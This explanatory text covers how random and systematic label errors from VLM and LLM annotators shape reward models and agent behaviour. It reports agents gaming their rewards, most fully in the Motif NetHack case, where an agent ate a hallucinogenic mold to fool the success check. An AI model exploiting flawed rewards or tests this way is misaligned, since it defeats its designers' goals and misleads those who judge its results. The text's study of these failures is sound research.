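The effect of wrong labels on the agent depends on which labels are wrong as well as how many. Suppose 30% are wrong. If the errors are random, a reward model with enough data can still learn which states are better. If they all favour one kind of picture, the reward model learns to overrate it, and the agent learns to produce it.

### Random errors

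Take two states A and B, and let p be the probability that an annotator who makes no slips prefers A. Now suppose that slips reverse each label with probability ε, the flip rate, whatever the pictures show. A label for A can come from a preference for A that survived or from a preference for B that a slip reversed, so its probability is

p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

Subtracting one half from both sides and rearranging gives

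p′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

The flips shrink every preference's distance from one half by the same factor. With a flip rate of 0.2, a 90% preference becomes 74% and a 60% preference becomes 56%. The preferred state stays ahead as long as the flip rate is below one half. At one half the labels contain no information, and above it the order reverses.

A weaker preference takes more labels to detect. With n labels on a pair, the share that favour A has a standard error of about 1/(2√n). For the preference to stand out, its distance from one half must be some multiple k of that error:

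(1 − 2ε)|p − ½| = k / (2√n), so n = k² / [4(1 − 2ε)²(p − ½)²]

The flip rate enters only through the factor 1/(1 − 2ε)².

| Flip rate | Preferences shrink to | Labels needed, compared with no flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% of their size | 1.6 times |
| 0.2 | 60% | 2.8 times |
| 0.3 | 40% | 6 times |
| 0.4 | 20% | 25 times |
| 0.45 | 10% | 100 times |

This is a rough guide that works best for close preferences, because one clean label is enough to settle an obvious pair. It shows why a fairly high error rate can be tolerable. Gemini 1.5 got about 30% of its labels wrong on three of the four Meta-World tasks where Luu and colleagues collected 10,000 comparisons each. If those errors were random, the 10,000 labels would be equivalent to about 1,600 clean ones, which may be plenty for a drawer task. The number of labels needed rises quickly as accuracy approaches chance. At GPT-4o-mini's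 58.2% accuracy on the button task, it would take about 37 labels to match one clean label.

Reward models for text behave roughly as the formula predicts. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced some of the labels in its training data with random ones. Replacing 25% of the labels gives a flip rate of about 0.125, because a random label is right about half the time. At that rate, accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, fell only from 84.3% to 80.4%. When every label was random, accuracy was 53.2%, close to chance.

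### Errors that follow a pattern

Systematic errors do harm when they change the order of states. The labels in *Beyond Binary Preferences* were grades on a scale, and shifting them systematically left accuracy between 80.8% and 84.6%, presumably because most of the shifted grades still favoured the same answer.

Suppose a VLM mistakes a robot arm lying across the front of a closed drawer for a fully open drawer, and judges every other picture correctly. The arm lies there in 5% of the saved pictures, and the drawer is at least slightly open in the rest. Then 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of random pairs contain one picture of each kind. The VLM wrongly picks the arm picture in all of them, so about 90% of its labels are right. Because these errors all favour the arm, the reward model learns to score it above an open drawer, and collecting more labels reinforces the mistake. If the same number of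 errors were random flips, the reward model would easily learn the correct order.

The agent then makes the labels worse. It can lay the arm across the drawer in a few steps, much sooner than it can grip the handle and pull, and it earns a high reward for every step it stays there. Once pictures of the arm across the drawer fill half of its memory, half of all random pairs contain one of these pictures and one other, so the share of wrong labels rises from under 10% to 50% without any change in the VLM. Tu and colleagues saw the opposite effect, with a better agent producing pairs that were easier to judge.

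Real annotators make errors of this kind. Klissarov and colleagues noticed that Llama 2 tended to prefer longer NetHack messages, regardless of their content, and warned that this could lower the quality of the reward. Their list of the highest-scoring messages includes "It's a wall.", which an agent could trigger at will by walking into one.

*Motif*'s count limits the damage. With each reward divided by the cube of the count, repeating one message forever earns at most

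r × (1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + …) ≈ 1.2r

where r is the reward for its first appearance. Walking into walls all game is therefore worth only 20% more than doing it once. The count gives less protection against the preference for long messages, since NetHack can print a great many different ones and each has its own count.

Errors can also come from knowledge that no longer applies. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues changed the meaning of the colours in Wordle and called the new game Eldrow. The language model's feedback matched the optimal values almost perfectly in ordinary Wordle but correlated very poorly with them in Eldrow. The model probably kept applying the familiar rules, in which case further queries would have repeated the mistake.

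An agent that maximises a learned score will seek out overrated states even if the errors in the scores are random. Suppose 100 states are equally good, and the errors in their scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the 100 scores will be about 0.25 too high on average, and the agent will prefer that state. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes the same problem in language models, where a reward model memorises wrong labels and the language model trained with it exploits the reward model's errors.

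New labels can correct some of these errors. If the reward model scores an unfamiliar state too high, the agent goes there, the program queries the VLM about it, and the new labels bring the score down. This is a good reason to keep collecting labels during training. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues make a theoretical version of this argument, that a learned reward becomes stale if it isn't updated on the current agent's data. But if the VLM itself overrates the state, the new labels confirm the error.

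### Experiments with deliberate errors

*B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for agents that learn from preferences, introduced a set of simulated teachers with different faults. Several earlier studies had used only a perfect teacher, which always prefers the clip with the higher total reward. *B-Pref* considers this unrealistic and adds, among others:

- a stochastic teacher, which is more likely to prefer the better clip when the gap in reward is larger
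- a mistaken teacher, which reverses each preference with probability ε
- a myopic teacher, which gives more weight to the end of a clip.

The first two teachers make random errors, but the myopic teacher's errors are systematic. Suppose it halves a reward's weight for each step between it and the end of the clip. A clip with rewards of 4, 1 and 1 has a total of 6, and one with rewards of 1, 1 and 3 has a total of 5. The myopic teacher values them at 2.5 and 3.75, so it prefers the worse clip every time. *RIME* (2024), a method designed for noisy preferences, also describes a teacher that reports a tie when two clips' total rewards differ by less than a tenth of the current agent's average over the same number of steps.

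The mistaken teacher fits the flip-rate formula exactly, but it is a poor model of a VLM. It reverses an obvious pair as often as a close one, whereas a VLM's errors are concentrated on close pairs and certain kinds of picture. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* makes the related criticism that most methods for learning from noisy labels don't let the error rate depend on the individual example.

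Müller and Kudenko ran the most relevant controlled experiment for images. They replaced the VLM in VLM-PBRS, their reward-shaping method, with a program that knew the correct labels for the Meta-World door task and reversed each one with a fixed probability. They trained 20 agents at each level of accuracy. More accurate labels led to faster learning, with improvements appearing from 60% accuracy upwards.

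The formula makes the 60% threshold less surprising. Training used about 5,000 labels. At a flip rate of 0.4, these are equivalent to about 200 clean ones, which may be enough to learn roughly which way a door opens.

Agents trained on labels that were less than 50% accurate did worse at first than agents with only the sparse reward, but later overtook them, even when every label was wrong. Some of the benefit at every level of accuracy may therefore come from the exploration that any extra reward encourages, rather than from correct labels.

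This result doesn't apply to methods that use the labels as the whole reward. The agents in the experiment also received a true reward of 1 for every step with the door open, and potential-based shaping can't change which policy is best. Without the true reward, nothing would correct a reversed score. Suppose the reward model gives a closed door 0.7 and an open one 0.1 at each step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total discounted reward is about 70 for keeping the door closed and about 10 for keeping it open. The agent would learn to leave the door closed, and further training would reinforce that behavior.

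The errors in the experiment were also random at every level between 0% and 100%, so the reward model could average them out. A VLM with 60% accuracy might be right about most pairs but consistently wrong about one type of state that the agent can easily reach. For a method that relies entirely on the labels, such errors matter much more than the accuracy figure suggests.

Müller and Kudenko also varied the number of labels, this time with the VLM's own answers on four Meta-World tasks. Agents did worst with 5 labels per round, or about 1,250 in total, and performed similarly with 10, 20 and 40. If random errors were the main obstacle, quadrupling the labels from 10 to 40 should have helped noticeably. Either 10 per round already gave a good enough ranking, or the remaining errors were ones that more labels can't fix.

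### Loss functions that tolerate errors

Another approach is to change how the reward model learns from each label. The usual cross-entropy loss is −ln P(label), where P(label) is the probability that the reward model gives to the label. The mean absolute error is simply

loss = 1 − P(label)

The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap between two scores has magnitude 1 − P for cross-entropy and P(1 − P) for mean absolute error, where P is the probability that the scores assign to the label.

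| Probability the reward model gives to the label | Push from cross-entropy | Push from mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 69% | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| 31% | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.05 |

With cross-entropy, the labels that contradict the reward model's predictions most have the greatest influence. With mean absolute error, those labels have almost no influence once the reward model is confident.

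It also has a useful mathematical property. The losses for a label and for its reverse always add up to 1. If L is the average loss on correct labels, the average loss when each label flips with probability ε is

(1 − ε)L + ε(1 − L) = ε + (1 − 2ε)L

As long as ε is below one half, random flips don't change which scores minimise L, but they make those scores harder to find with limited data. With cross-entropy, however, flips shrink the gap between the scores.

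The argument holds only if every pair has the same flip rate. Suppose a VLM wrongly prefers one type of state in 60% of comparisons. Cross-entropy is lowest when the reward model prefers that state with 60% probability. Mean absolute error keeps falling as that probability approaches 100%, so training on it strengthens the mistake. If the labels are split evenly, the mean absolute error is one half whatever scores the reward model assigns, so it gives the model nothing to learn from.

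This may be why the mean absolute error, which helped Luu and colleagues so much with ratings, did little for comparisons. It improved Wang and colleagues' pairwise method only slightly, and it made no clear difference to VLM-PBRS.

Luu and colleagues suspect that ambiguous pairs are the cause, while Müller and Kudenko suspect Ovis2's tendency to choose the second image. Both explanations are plausible because the groups used different models. In both cases, the loss has no correct majority to recover.

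Luu and colleagues' data suggest that many of a VLM's errors are consistent. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate the same expert attempts ten times, with the temperature set to zero to minimise randomness, and the ratings varied only a little. Counting only "good" and "bad" ratings, 90% were right for sweeping, 65% for the drawer and 67% for soccer. If the ratings are stable and about a third are wrong in the last two tasks, most of the wrong ones must recur from one repeat to the next, so a majority vote over repeats wouldn't remove them. Luu and colleagues consider the inconsistencies minor enough for their loss to handle, but this doesn't address the consistent errors.

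Luu and colleagues also tried label smoothing, which replaces a definite label with a slightly uncertain one. With three ratings and a smoothing rate of 0.1, the recorded rating gets a weight of about 93% and the other two get about 3% each. Smoothing didn't help on the drawer task. They think this is because it assumes a fixed rate of uniform errors, and that rate is hard to estimate for a VLM.

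The same group had more success with dropout when training a policy directly on comparisons, without a reward model. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training so that the network can't rely too heavily on individual examples. The best amount of dropout depended on the task. Leaving out pairs that the VLM labeled equal also consistently improved the results.

### Changing the annotator

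If labels determine what the agent learns, a better annotator should produce a better agent. *Motif* tested this with Llama 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Klissarov and colleagues kept the same pairs of messages and changed only the labels, then trained agents to reach the third level of the dungeon, using the learned reward plus a reward for reaching that level. Agents trained on labels from larger models succeeded more often.

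Chen and colleagues did the same with three VLMs on ten tasks. The next table shows the agents' success rates and the accuracy of the labels, which was measured with the prompt used to train the agents. Each success rate comes from three runs, with five test episodes at the best point of each run.

| Task | Gemini 2.0 Flash: labels right | Agent succeeds | Phi-3.5-Vision: labels right | Agent succeeds | MiniCPM-o 2.6: labels right | Agent succeeds |
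|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 91% | 100% | 50% | 67% | 50% | 100% |
| Straightening a rope | 82% | 100% | 59% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Carrying water | 58% | 100% | 50% | 33% | 44% | 67% |
| Pushing a ball | 73% | 100% | 52% | 100% | 53% | 100% |
| Sweeping a cube | 87% | 100% | 69% | 100% | 54% | 100% |
| Opening a drawer | 84% | 100% | 54% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Fighting a spider | 82% | 85% | 63% | 83% | 53% | 52% |
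| Milking a cow | 78% | 95% | 90% | 81% | 72% | 43% |
| Shearing a sheep | 80% | 70% | 90% | 53% | 72% | 33% |
| Hunting a cow | 76% | 52% | 66% | 37% | 53% | 19% |

The three annotators rank in the same order on accuracy and on success when each is averaged over all ten tasks. Accuracy was 79% for Gemini, 64% for Phi and 57% for MiniCPM, and success was 90%, 75% and 71%, respectively. Chen and colleagues also describe the two measures as broadly consistent.

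The pattern is less clear in individual tasks. In the first six, agents often succeeded every time with labels that were barely better than chance. This may be partly because the tasks are easy. Agents that received only a sparse reward for success also reached 100% on all six, so random exploration must have been enough to find the goal. The 100 test pairs also can't show whether the labeling errors were scattered or fell on the states that mattered.

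The choice of annotator made a large difference on the four Minecraft tasks, which are harder. Average success was about 76% with Gemini's labels, 64% with Phi's and 37% with MiniCPM's. Agents trained only on the sparse reward, a simple signal of success, averaged 46%, so they did better than those trained on MiniCPM's labels. But accuracy still didn't fully predict the results. Phi was right on 90% of the cow-milking and sheep-shearing pairs, more than Gemini, but agents trained on its labels did worse on both tasks. This may be chance, since there were only three runs per task, but it would also happen if Phi's errors, though fewer, were easier for an agent to exploit.

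The choice of prompt can change the agent as much as the choice of model. When Klissarov and colleagues told Llama 2 to prefer agents that engage in combat, the resulting agent killed 150% more monsters than one trained with a prompt that gave no hints. The combat prompt also raised the reward for messages about attacking the hero's pet dog, while the usual prompt ranked harming a pet near the bottom. The labels were correct given the instruction, so the unwanted behaviour came from the instruction.

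### The agent that hallucinated its goal

In *Motif*'s best-known failure, the labels weren't obviously wrong either. The agent had to find the Oracle, a character who lives deeper than the fifth level of the NetHack dungeon. The simulator gave a reward of 50 when the Oracle appeared near the hero. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations. With Llama 2's reward added to the simulator's, the agent succeeded in about 30% of games.

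When Klissarov and colleagues looked at how it did this, they found that it almost never went past the first level. It had learned a different routine:

1. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
2. It killed the mold and immediately ate the corpse, which made the hero hallucinate.
3. It looked for another monster and stayed close without attacking, even if the monster attacked first.
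4. Because of the hallucination, the game displayed the monster as a series of other characters. If the hero lived long enough, one of these was the Oracle, and the simulator recorded a success.

An agent trained only on the task reward never discovered this, and one trained only on Llama 2's reward played sensibly. Klissarov and colleagues call the problem "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards that work acceptably on their own can produce bad behaviour when combined.

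Correcting the labels wouldn't necessarily have prevented this, so the problem is more than label noise. The routine depends on staying alive, killing monsters and eating, which are all useful in NetHack. Among the highest-scoring messages were "You kill the newt!" and "There is a sewer rat corpse here; eat it?" Rewards like these may well have taught the agent the skills it needed for the exploit. An expert checking the labels would probably have found little wrong with them.

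The real fault was in the simulator's test for success, which checked only whether a nearby character looked like the Oracle. Agents trained on the task reward alone weren't capable enough to exploit this, so better labels could make the problem worse. Klissarov and colleagues report that agents found the Oracle much more consistently with labels from the 70-billion-parameter model than with labels from the two smaller ones. If those successes were mostly hallucinations, as the default task allows, the best annotator's labels were also the most effective at training agents to exploit the test. Potential-based shaping wouldn't have removed the incentive either, since it preserves the best policies for the original reward, which counted a hallucinated Oracle as a real one.

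A small change to the prompt removed the behaviour. In the new version, Llama 2 had to summarise the "meaning and obvious effect" of each message, comment on its uncertainty, and choose the message most likely to show improvement. The new prompt also used the word "messages" for the texts instead of "descriptions". An agent trained with the resulting labels went down through the dungeon to look for the real Oracle.

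That solution is fragile, because hallucinating would still have earned the reward and the new labels just happened to lead the agent to different behaviour. The difference would also have been hard to predict. When the task was to maximise the game score, agents trained with the two prompts did not perform significantly differently, so a designer who tested only on that task would have had no reason to prefer either prompt.

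Klissarov and colleagues also corrected the test so that finding the Oracle counted only if the hero wasn't hallucinating. The agent with the combined rewards still completed the task, though less often than before.
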